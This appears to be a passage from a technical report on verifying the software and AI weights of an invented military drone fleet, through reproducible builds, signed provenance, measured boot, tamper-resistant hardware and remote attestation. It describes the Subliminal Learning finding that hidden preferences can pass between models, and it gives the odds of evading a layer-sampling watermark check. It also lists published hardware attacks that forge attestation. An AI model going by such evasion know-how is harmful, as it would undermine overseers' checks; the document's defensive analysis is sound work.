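A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Many builds aren't, often for trivial reasons. For example, if the build tool writes the time into the program, builds at 10:00 and 10:01 have different hashes. Developers prevent such differences by setting a standard time, sorting files in a fixed order and recording the exact version of every tool. Volunteers working on Debian, a large Linux system, have made more than 90% of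 its packages reproducible in tests.

For the invented fleet, two government laboratories could each build the drone's inference software from the supplier's source. If the laboratories' hashes match each other but not the supplier's, the inspectorate withholds its signature until someone explains the difference. This comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the doctored file existed only on one company's server. SolarWinds now builds its products in several separate environments and compares the results.

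The laboratories have to obtain their tools and libraries independently. If 3CX's compromised build had used a tampered library, and 3CX had sent that library to both laboratories, all three results would have matched. Rebuilding would also have missed the xz backdoor, because everyone who started from the published archive would have reproduced the hidden code. Someone still has to review the source, and the supplier has to let the laboratories see it.

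### Signed records of each step

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for recording how a program was made. Google proposed it in 2021, and the OpenSSF now maintains it. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record of the source and build process. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't interfere with another or reach the key that signs the records.

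in-toto, which began at New York University, covers the whole chain. The project owner signs a plan that lists each step, who may perform it and which files must pass unchanged to the next step. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If the reviewed source has hash A and the build record lists hash B as its input, the final check fails. The plan can also require two builders to produce the same output.

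These records would have revealed that the xz release archive did not come directly from the reviewed repository. They help less when the attacker has compromised the build system. SolarWinds' build server could have recorded an accurate hash of the clean source and then compiled the doctored file. Ultralytics' record was accurate and helped investigators find the point of entry, but it didn't protect users who had already installed the package.

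The service that decides which builds to trust can also have flaws. npm's Trusted Publishing accepts packages from a designated build process, so developers don't need to store a long-lived password. The company Bloom Security reported a weakness in how the system handled short names called slugs (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

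A malicious compiler can produce a malicious program from clean source code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how such a compiler could hide itself. When it compiles the login program, it makes it accept a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts the code for both of these tricks. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find it clean, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another malicious compiler.

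Two laboratories that use the same tampered compiler will produce identical malicious programs. Computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for such tampering in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler.

1. The laboratory uses the unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. The result contains different instructions from the suspect compiler, because the unrelated compiler translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
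2. The laboratory uses this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. It compares the final result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the two files are identical, because two compilers that follow the same source translate it the same way. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick, the files differ. The unrelated compiler can contain other malicious code, as long as that code doesn't produce the same hidden changes. Wheeler used the method successfully on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

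Another approach is to start from a program so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a series of larger tools, ending with a full compiler. In 2023 the developers of the Guix software system did this from a 357-byte program. Both approaches need source code, which may be a problem for a drone. The final translation into a graphics processor's instructions often depends on the chip maker's closed-source compiler, with no independent compiler to test it against.

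### Which remedies work for weights

Keys held in hardware protect a weights file the same way they protect a program, because the signing device handles only a hash. Signed records of each step also work for weights, and the OpenSSF's format for signed model manifests already includes an in-toto record. Every remedy applies in full to the ordinary software around the model, including the inference program and the training code. An attacker who altered the training code during a build, as attackers did to SolarWinds' software, could corrupt the weights without touching the training data.

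For model weights, the equivalent of an independent build is rerunning the training, which costs far more. A laboratory can rebuild a program in minutes or hours, and can do so again for every release. A mismatch in software is also easier to explain, because engineers can find the part of the program that differs and trace it back to the source. Changing a single training image can alter almost every number in the weights, so engineers comparing two weights files can tell that they differ but have little idea why.

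A reviewer who had looked closely at the xz archive could have found the malicious instructions, because they were written in a programming language. But nobody can reliably find malicious changes to a model by reading two billion weights.

Thompson's problem does have a counterpart in model training, because developers increasingly use one model to label or write the training data for the next. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. A hidden loyalty might pass from one model to the next in a similar way, and an auditor who read all the training data might not notice.

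Wheeler's test can't settle the matter because it relies on untampered compilers built from the same source producing identical output. Even untampered labelling models will disagree about some blurred images, and the models trained on their labels will have different weights, so a mismatch would be normal. The owl experiments suggest a partial defence, since the preference generally did not pass between models that started from different base models. An air force could require its supplier to label images with a model unrelated to the one it is training. That would reduce the risk from this route, but it would not give an inspector a hash to compare.

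## Hardware that measures start-up and resists tampering

Suppose the invented air force signs a clean release and a depot installs it on drone 417. If an attacker later alters the drone's software, the altered software can still report the approved hash. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't help, because the operating system loads both and supplies every file they read. A tampered operating system can run one set of weights and give the checking program a clean copy of another. Tampered firmware can feed the operating system false data in the same way. Each layer therefore depends on the one below it, down to a root of trust, the small piece of hardware or fixed code that has to be assumed sound for any later check to be reliable.

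### From fixed code to the model loader

A processor first runs code that its maker stored permanently in the chip's read-only memory (ROM). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the stages that follow on a server, and a drone's computer can start in much the same way. The ROM code loads the firmware, which prepares the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, which finds and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls all access to the hardware and starts ordinary programs. On the drone, one of these is the model loader, which reads the weights and configuration from storage and passes them to the inference software.

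Under secure boot, each stage in this chain checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to a protected record before running it. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a malicious kernel will run undetected until someone compares the record with the approved hashes.

Secure boot works on a drone with no radio link, but it accepts anything with a valid signature. If an attacker steals the signing key and installs a rogue kernel, secure boot lets it run, but measured boot records a hash that matches no approved kernel. A drone should therefore have both. Neither helps if the attacker can replace the first code that takes a measurement, which is why the leak of MSI's keys for first start-up code was serious.

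### The extend rule

The protected record usually sits in a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip has a set of registers, each large enough for one hash. The start-up registers return to zero when the computer powers on. After that, software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them:

$$\text{new register} = H(\text{old register}\,\|\,\text{measurement})$$

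Here *H* is the hash function, the measurement is the hash of the component about to run, and the two bars join the values end to end. The toy rule from the tree of hashes (3 × left + 7 × right, keeping the last two digits) can stand in for *H*.

| Component | Measurement | Working | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 3 × 0 + 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 |
| Kernel | 45 | 3 × 84 + 7 × 45 = 567 | 67 |
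| Model loader | 30 | 3 × 67 + 7 × 30 = 411 | 11 |

The order of measurement matters because each new value depends on the one before. If the drone measured the model loader before the kernel, the register would go from 84 to 62 and then to 01, even though the three components are the same.

Suppose an attacker installs a kernel whose measurement is 46. The bootloader records 46 before the kernel runs, so the malicious kernel cannot prevent the entry. The register reads 74 after the kernel's measurement is recorded and 32 after the genuine model loader's. To hide the change, the kernel would have to extend the register with a value that turns 32 into 11. That value is 45 under the toy rule and is easy to calculate, but finding such a value is not feasible with SHA-256.

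Any program may extend a register, because the command requires no authorisation, according to O'Reilly's *TPM Capabilities*. This doesn't allow forgery, since a program can add entries but can't remove them. A malicious program could add a meaningless entry and make a sound drone fail its check, but it couldn't make a bad drone pass. The book describes an early version of the standard, in which measurements are 160 bits, the length of a SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 is vulnerable to collisions, so a weapon needs a newer chip that supports longer hashes.

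The final register value doesn't show which components ran, so the computer also keeps a log of every measurement in ordinary memory. Whoever checks the drone repeats the calculation from the log, and if someone has edited the log, the result won't match the register. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces a 136-entry log from an ordinary Linux computer. Some entries cover settings. For example, the Linux start-up software systemd measures its own configuration file and any options passed to the kernel. Without these measurements, an attacker might go undetected by leaving the kernel untouched and starting it with its file checks switched off.

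### Adding the weights to the record

The start-up chain measures programs, but the weights are data. If the measurements stop at the model loader, an attacker can replace the 4 GB weights file without changing any register.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can close this gap. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, explains that an administrator writes rules specifying which files to measure. When a program first opens a matching file, the kernel hashes it, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register. A separate appraisal mode blocks access to a file with a bad hash or signature. For the invented drone, the rules would have to specify the weights, the configuration file, the target library and the camera calibration.

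Some details of IMA could mislead an inspector. Appraisal ignores file names, so if someone swapped two approved target libraries, the drone would accept the coastal library in place of the mountain one. The measurement log includes the names and would reveal the swap. However, the log normally records each hash only once, so if a crew loads the approved weights, then an unapproved file, then the approved weights again, the log doesn't show which file is in use. An inspector should therefore fail a drone if its log has recorded any unapproved hash since power-on.

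The model loader could instead do the measuring. Engineers would put the approved manifest's root hash among the kernel's start-up options, so the register covers it. The loader would then hash every file, extend a register with the results, and stop if anything differed from the manifest. Gloria Z describes a similar setup at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments. The start-up options commit the machine to one configuration file, and a small program enforces that file before anything else runs. The program also collects a signed report from each graphics processor, which needs its own root of trust because it has separate memory and firmware.

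Gloria Z thinks an incomplete record is perhaps the most likely failure, because an attacker can exploit it without breaking any hash function. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and found that settings that were not measured were a major source of vulnerabilities.

Even a complete record describes only what the drone loaded, because IMA does not detect changes to memory after a program first opens a file. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes measured boot to catch cheating in computer games, confirmed this limit in tests. If malicious code lowers the confidence threshold in memory after take-off, the registers stay the same. Crews can limit how long such a change lasts by switching each drone fully off before every flight, which clears its working memory and forces new measurements. A quick restart, in which one kernel starts another directly, doesn't reset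 the registers.

### Chips and enclosures that protect the keys

The security chip signs the register values with a secret key so that a remote inspector can trust them. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false values, so weapons need parts that resist physical attack. US programmes record their choices of these parts in classified annexes, so most public detail comes from commercial hardware.

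Many military electronics use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a design file. Some FPGAs load an encrypted design file and decrypt it with a key inside the chip. In the invented drone, an FPGA might sharpen camera images before they reach the model. An attacker who altered the design file could blur certain vehicles without changing the weights, so the manifest must include that file.

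A chip can also use a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences unique to each copy instead of storing the key permanently. *Part II* of a study of tamper-resistant hardware for AI data centres (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests deriving the key from a conductive mesh in the walls of an enclosure. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key. This design needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, and a skilled attacker may be able to read the key from the chip's wiring while it is in use.

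Other enclosures use active sensors. A circuit monitors the mesh and can also detect unusual temperature, voltage, radiation or laser light. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the keys within milliseconds or permanently disables the chip. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the main power is off, which could be a problem for a drone that spends years in storage. A hard landing might also trigger them falsely and leave an undamaged drone unable to start. A simpler enclosure only shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit often and the air force can tolerate discovering the tampering late.

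US and Canadian authorities certify such devices under a standard called FIPS 140, whose highest level is 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four products at that level and found no public report of anyone breaking them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. They still judge that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The time and resources needed per device are unknown, but they matter a great deal for a fleet, because an attacker who needed a laboratory and a month for each drone could not alter 300 of them unnoticed.

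### Anti-tamper policy and its original aim

The Pentagon introduced its anti-tamper policy in 1999 to keep US technology out of foreign hands, because weapons might be exported, stolen or lost in combat, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Early techniques included encrypting software and coating chips so that nobody could remove them intact.

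The Department of Defense's main directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, revised in 2020), defines anti-tamper as engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical information, in order to hinder countermeasures, the transfer of technology, and "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering". But a depot technician can load last year's configuration, or a minister can get a rogue version signed, without reverse-engineering anything. A drone could meet all the directive's requirements and still run unapproved weights, because whoever holds the encryption key can encrypt a different file. The Pentagon covers trust in a weapon's critical functions in a separate instruction, 5200.44, which a U.S. Air Force supplement lists alongside the anti-tamper directive.

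Tamper resistance can also conflict with inspection. A coating that stops an enemy from reading a memory chip also stops an inspector, and an enclosure that erases its keys when opened does so no matter who opens it. Designers can add an inspection port, but that gives attackers another way in.

Programme managers decide which technologies are critical, and GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) found that their decisions varied widely. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another decided that a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies was classified. A manager who reasoned that way today might leave a model built from commercial software unprotected.

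Adding protection late was also expensive and disruptive. It raised one programme's unit cost by an estimated 10% and contributed to a six-month delay in another. In a third, a protective coating made the system malfunction, and a national laboratory's replacement melted key components before the contractor found a coating that worked. These cases are more than 20 years old, so the figures are a poor guide to current prices. But late additions still cause difficulty because a coating or enclosure affects heat, weight and maintenance, which engineers settle early in a design.

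### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware that other security measures depended on. The programmable chips below could be part of a drone, while the processors with encrypted memory are more relevant to planning servers and machines that train models.

| Finding | Hardware | Access and cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3, 2012 | An FPGA sold for military use | Physical access, low-cost equipment | Access to the chip's protected design |
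| Starbleed, 2020 | Xilinx 7-series and Virtex-6 FPGAs | The chip's configuration interface, sometimes remotely, with no sophisticated tools | Decryption of the design, and on the 7-series a way to replace it |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, about $50 | Corruption or replay of protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, up to about $1,000 | Recovery of secrets from protected memory |
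| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Forged attestation reports |
| EPYC Milan, 2026 | AMD server processors | Software only | Theft of the chip's root secret |
| *Hello Again*, 2026 | Intel and AMD personal computers | Physical access, a custom circuit board | Defeat of rollback protection |

The ProASIC3 finding is the most disputed. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods reported finding a hidden function in the chip's test circuitry that gave access to its design, and the key that unlocked it. They called it the first documented backdoor in a real military-grade chip. Microsemi, the manufacturer, denied designing any feature that would bypass a customer's security. Schneier (2012) expressed doubt in the title of his post, *Backdoor Found (Maybe)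 in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. Slashdot's *Backdoor Found In China-Made US Military Chip* noted that nobody else had confirmed the result and that Skorobogatov was trying to sell the scanning technology. Skorobogatov rejected early reports that blamed China, according to ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor*.

A leftover test function seems at least as plausible as a deliberate backdoor, but the motive makes little difference to an inspector. Skorobogatov and Woods found the function in the silicon rather than in firmware, so someone with the key could change the design while every file on the chip still matched its approved hash.

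Starbleed is better established. Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar described it in *The Unpatchable Silicon* as a flaw in the chips themselves, which an update can't remove. The affected families made up a large part of the Xilinx FPGAs then in use, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2020). SecurityWeek reported that Xilinx told customers to design their products so that attackers would struggle to get close physical access. An air force with affected chips would have to replace them or rely on the enclosure around them.

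The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all use a small device fitted between a server's memory and its circuit board. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the devices for the first two at $50 to $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that TEE.fail, the latest of the three, extends to Intel's newer processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness that Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix.

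The forged reports are the most serious result for verification. TEE.fail describes an attack that runs work on a graphics processor outside the protected environment and still passes Nvidia's attestation check. A supplier who used this attack could train on undeclared images and produce a signed record of honest training.

Processor makers have long excluded physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, treats the new attacks as confirming that this exclusion is correct. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), objecting that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against. His objection applies directly to a supplier that trains in its own building. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends running such checks on machines that belong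 to a neutral party. Guarded data centres make these attacks much harder, but only if the guards are independent of the supplier being checked.

Guards cannot stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. The processor derives its signing keys from that secret, so anyone who steals it can sign reports that present an outdated machine as fully updated. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a weakness in how AMD uses the counters that prevent a computer from returning to an older state. The weakness doesn't depend on any flaw in the memory chip that holds the counter. The invented drone relies on a similar counter to reject release 7, so its designers should have the whole circuit tested, including the connection between the counter and the processor.

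Even if the chip has no flaws, the military must trust its manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for any software without possessing the chip. An air force could reduce this risk by recording each drone's public key at the factory and accepting only reports signed with those keys. It would still have to trust that nobody kept a copy of the secret keys. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders examine the circuits, but outsiders cannot yet inspect the factory that makes the chips.

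### Audits and old platforms

Attackers often don't need to break the hardware. GAO's 2018 audit of weapon cybersecurity found that testers took control of systems under development with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. The causes included poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Measured boot wouldn't have fixed these problems, because a drone that runs the approved version with a weak password still produces the expected start-up record.

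The Intercept (2018) reports that some operators had seen so many false warnings that they ignored signs of a simulated attack. Crews would probably ignore failed start-up checks too if the checks often failed for trivial reasons, such as a missing calibration entry after a camera change. The Intercept also reports that one programme took months to apply patches that were due within three weeks, because each needed so much testing. A follow-up by GAO (2021) found that some weapon contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies, so a buyer who wants measured boot must write it into the contract.

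Weapons already in service are harder to secure than new ones. Suppose 300 of the hypothetical drones have an older computer with rewritable firmware and no security chip such as a TPM. Adding a TPM would not be enough, because it records whatever measurements it receives. Malicious firmware could send it the approved hashes and then load something else. The retrofit would also have to make the first code that runs at start-up unchangeable.

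A different retrofit would put a small guard module between the drone's storage and its computer. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar component for AI chips, which they call an interlock. The weights would pass through the module, which could hash the file and block it if the hash didn't match the manifest. The module wouldn't depend on the drone's own software, but it could check only the data passing through it, so it would miss malicious code already in the computer's firmware. A technician could also disconnect the module, so it and the computer would need to share a tamper-resistant enclosure.

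Replacing the whole computer gives the strongest result but takes the most work. A new processor may round numbers differently, so the testers would have to repeat at least part of their trials, and the authority would have to approve the new combination. An air force could reasonably replace the computers during a scheduled overhaul. Until then, it should list the 300 drones as having no root of trust, so that inspectors read their storage on a bench instead of accepting the drones' own reports.

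## Remote attestation of a running system

Measured boot gives drone 417 a protected record of what it loaded. Remote attestation lets the people who need that record read it without visiting the airfield, which may be 1,000 kilometres away. The drone's security chip signs the record, along with evidence that the signature is new, and the drone sends both over a network.

### Who does what

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines the roles in attestation but no message formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as an informational document, so a supplier who promises to follow it commits to little more than using its terminology.

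| Role | Job | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | Drone 417 |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with what it should be and issues a result | A verification server |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The mission server, which holds the keys to encrypted mission files |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The authority that keeps the approved manifest |
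| Endorser | Confirms that the device's hardware can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the security chip |
| Verifier owner | Writes the rules for judging evidence | Whoever controls the verification server |

One organisation can hold several roles. If an air force supplies the reference values, runs the verifier and acts on the result, it is checking itself.

The drone's camera también needs checking, because its FPGA has its own design file. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router in which one unit collects signed evidence from the others and forwards it. The drone's main computer could do the same for the FPGA. The verifier would then need a list of the parts each drone should have, since a compromised main computer could omit the evidence from one of them.

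### One exchange for drone 417

On Tuesday morning the drone is at its depot with an encrypted mission file and no key to open it.

1. The drone creates a new pair of keys for this session and asks the mission server for the mission key.
2. The verification server sends a challenge through the mission server. The challenge is a long random number, or nonce, that it has never used before.
3. The drone's security chip signs its register values together with the nonce and a hash of the session's public key. The drone returns the signature, the public key and its measurement log.
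4. The mission server forwards everything to the verification server, which checks the signature against the public key that the factory recorded for drone 417. It confirms the nonce, recalculates the register from the log, and compares each entry with the manifest.
5. If everything matches, the verification server signs a favourable result. The mission server encrypts the mission key with the session's public key, so that only this drone can decrypt it.

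In the toy start-up example, the register held 11 after the drone measured its model loader. The loader then adds the root of the toy release, which was 30, and the register becomes the last two digits of 3 × 11 + 7 × 30 = 243, or 43. If someone has edited the configuration file, the root is 51, and the same calculation gives 3 × 11 + 7 × 51 = 390, or 90. Because 90 does not match the expected 43, the verification server rejects the drone and the mission server withholds the key.

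Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes nearly the same exchange for AI servers, except that the released key decrypts the model's weights. An air force could use both kinds of key.

Withholding a key stops only software that needs it. An attacker who has installed rogue weights can also supply a rogue mission file, and then doesn't need the real one. The key should therefore also unlock something the attacker can't easily replace, such as the data link to other forces or the electronics that arm the weapon.

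A fielded system can also require attestation from the computers that command it. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that dangerous equipment, such as a power grid, could accept commands only from computers that have passed a check. A drone could apply the same rule to its ground station, which would have made the fake update to Quantum Systems' planning software less useful for reaching aircraft.

### What the challenge prevents

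Without a challenge, an attacker could record the drone's report on Monday, replace the weights overnight, and send the same report on Tuesday. The signature would be genuine and the register values correct. If each challenge includes a new nonce, the verifier can detect the replay because the report contains Monday's nonce instead of Tuesday's.

The number also has to be unpredictable. If the verification server counted upwards, an attacker with an hour's access to an uncompromised drone could have its chip sign answers to the next hundred challenges and save them for later.

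Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the main cases on a workstation with software that imitates a TPM. The checker accepted a correct, fresh report. It rejected a report with a different model measurement, an old report replayed against a new challenge, and a valid report with a forged record of the AI's output attached. The test shows that the logic works, but not that any real machine is secure, because the chip was simulated and the "model measurement" was a stand-in value instead of the hash of a real model.

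A rogue drone might pass the challenge to a sound drone and return that drone's answer as its own. This fails if the verifier accepts only signatures made with the key recorded for drone 417. Even if the verifier accepted any drone's signature, the mission server would encrypt the mission key for the sound drone's session, so the rogue drone couldn't read it.

The nonce proves when the chip signed, but not when the drone measured its files. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign values long after collecting them. For example, a drone that last measured its files at startup a week ago will sign those old hashes along with today's nonce.

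Two methods can replace individual challenges. In the first, a server broadcasts one number to the whole fleet every ten minutes, and each drone includes the latest number in its report. The verifier then doesn't have to track 1,000 separate challenges, but an attacker can reuse a report until the number changes. The second method, a signed timestamp, needs no challenge but requires a clock that the drone's software can't reset, which many trusted execution environments lack.

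### Checking each time or carrying a pass

In the exchange above, the mission server forwards the evidence to the verifier each time. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model because it resembles an employer checking an applicant's claims with former employers. In their passport model, the drone sends its evidence to the verifier once and receives a signed result, which it can then show to any mission server that has the verifier's public key.

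Suppose a drone visits three airfields in a day. Under the background-check model, each airfield needs a working connection to the verifier, and the drone answers three challenges. With a passport valid for 24 hours, the drone answers one challenge in the morning and the airfields need no connection. But if a technician at the second airfield installs last year's configuration at noon, the third airfield will still accept the morning's passport.

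The air force can reduce that risk by tying the passport to the session key and having the drone keep the secret half only in working memory. Each airfield would ask the drone to prove that it still has the secret half. Restarting the drone would erase the secret half, so a change that requires a restart would also cancel the passport.

Passports also reveal less when a drone lands at an ally's base. The ally needs only the signed result, whereas the full evidence lists the drone's firmware and software versions, which would help an attacker choose a known weakness. For the invented fleet, it seems best to check the evidence afresh wherever there is a connection, and to issue passports lasting a few hours for flights to places without one.

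### Servers with AI accelerators

The hypothetical planning server runs its language model on a graphics processor (GPU), which a report from the main processor doesn't cover. On current NVIDIA systems, the main processor and the GPU each sign a separate report. The main processor runs the software in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the host computer can't read, and reports what it loaded at launch.

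*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how the GPU's attestation report works. Fixed code in the GPU starts first and authenticates the firmware. The GPU then derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip and measurements of that firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's own certificate, checks the report's signature, and compares the measurements with the expected ones. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this lets the verifier confirm that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU in its confidential mode.

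On the newer Blackwell chips, the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the chain of reports passes (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The hardware also encrypts data sent between the main processor and the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead from that encrypted path of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

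The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, and the main processor's covers the software present at launch, so neither necessarily identifies the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with any model, because it seldom has to change and all parties can audit it. With such a program, a server running the approved planning model and a server running last year's model can produce identical launch reports. Sokolov notes that attesting a particular model version takes extra engineering, which some deployments lack.

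*Attestable Audit* closes the gap much as the drone's model loader does, by having the server program hash the weights and put the hash into the signed evidence. The verifier can trust that hash because the launch report identifies the server program, whose source code is open to inspection. The weights can stay secret. Anyone who receives an attestation report for a planning server should first check whether it includes a hash of the weights, because without one, a pass shows only that the server started correctly.

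### Attesting the model and its output

Some recent designs also attest what a model did, or keep checking it during use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, from September 2026, hashes the weights once at start-up and signs a record for each answer, linking that hash to the prompt, the input and the output. An investigator could use such a record to establish which model and instructions produced a target recommendation. Generating a full hardware signature for every record is relatively slow, so the system can create a signing key inside the protected environment, have the hardware attest that key once, and use it for every later record. In one set of tests, this reduced signing overhead about 24-fold.

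*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for phones and similar devices, whose processors are closer to a drone's. It was designed for a commercial purpose, to stop resellers from replacing a manufacturer's language model. Protected memory on such devices is too small for a whole model, so AttestLLM checks a watermark instead of a hash. Before release, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer's outputs on secret test inputs encode a secret signature. During use, a protected program regularly copies a few randomly chosen layers and tests them. If any layer gives the wrong signature, the device resets.

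The chance of evading one check depends on how many layers the attacker altered. If a model has *M* layers, the attacker alters *t* of them and each check samples *k*, the chance is

$$p = \binom{M-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}$$

If an attacker alters 4 layers of a 36-layer model and each check samples 4 layers, the chance that a single check misses all the altered layers is 61%. The chance of evading ten checks, which span 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) at the default setting, is about 0.7%. If the attacker alters only one layer, the chance of evasion is 89% per check and about 31% over ten checks.

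A watermark is also weaker evidence of identity than a hash, because it shows only that a layer still produces the right signature, and a small enough change to the weights might not affect that signature. Adding the watermark changes the weights, so testers would have to examine the watermarked version. If every drone had its own signature, the fleet would carry 1,000 slightly different weights files, and no single approved hash would match them all. AttestLLM also assumes an uncompromised operating system, but an attacker who reaches a drone's software may well control the operating system.

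If a server holds several models, malicious input might cause it to answer with the wrong one even when the hashes are right. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by modifying the program during compilation so that a small monitor checks nearly all writes to memory and every jump whose destination the program chooses as it runs. Only the requested model's code may write to the output area. The monitor keeps four flags, which record that the model started, that it finished, and that no forbidden write or jump occurred. The processor signs the flags together with the input and output.

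| Source | Test machine and models | Added time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Intel server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU; three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 58 to 65 seconds at start-up, then under 0.2% per answer | Doesn't measure the weights again after start-up |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory; six language models with 1 to 15 billion weights | 8.3% to 9.3% per token, plus about 7% more energy | Relies on the operating system |
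| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel server without a GPU; decision trees and small neural networks, at most 29 MB | On average 7% for trees and 113% for neural networks | Can't see writes made by a GPU |

The first row compares a model with and without the extra records, both inside a trusted execution environment. The added delay was under 2 milliseconds for every request, so the 113% in the last row is less prohibitive than it looks. Model size is the greater obstacle, because the largest model tested was less than 1% the size of the drone's weights file.

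All of these are laboratory prototypes, and none of the papers reports that an armed force attests the weights in a fielded system. They don't establish whether any force does this or has publicly said that it does. A force that does might keep the practice secret, as US programmes do with their choice of protective hardware.

### Objections and replies

Sokolov accepts that attestation moves trust to the hardware maker and the verifier. An air force can protect itself from counterfeits by accepting only its own drones' keys, but this does not protect it from a backdoor in the genuine chip or from physical attacks that extract the chip's key. Attestation is still worthwhile for a fleet, because far more people can connect a laptop to a drone than can subvert its security chip.

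Reference values also go out of date. If depots update 100 drones a day, release 8 takes ten days to reach the whole fleet, and the verifier has to accept release 7 in the meantime. During those days, an attacker could roll an updated drone back to release 7 and it would still pass attestation. The verifier can prevent this by recording the newest release each drone has reported and rejecting anything older from that drone. On planning servers, a new GPU driver changes the measurements even when the model stays the same. If the new reference values arrive late, sound servers fail attestation, and their operators will be tempted to switch off the check.

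The verifier becomes an attractive target because whoever controls it can approve rogue drones or fail all 1,000 sound ones just before an operation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing doesn't cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account and edits the key service's rules to grant himself access to the weights. Running the key service on the owner's machine removes that route, but the owner must then write code to validate attestation reports, which is difficult to do correctly. For the invented fleet, any change to the verifier's rules or reference values should need as many signatures as a new release. The mission server can also require the verifier to attest its own software first.

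A report describes the drone's software at one moment, and the software could change a second later. Requesting reports more often won't reveal the change if the drone only re-signs the measurements it took at start-up. It has to measure its files again, which a restart forces it to do. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a machine unless it keeps receiving fresh, favourable results. That would suit a planning server, but not a drone in flight.

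### Who should run the verifier

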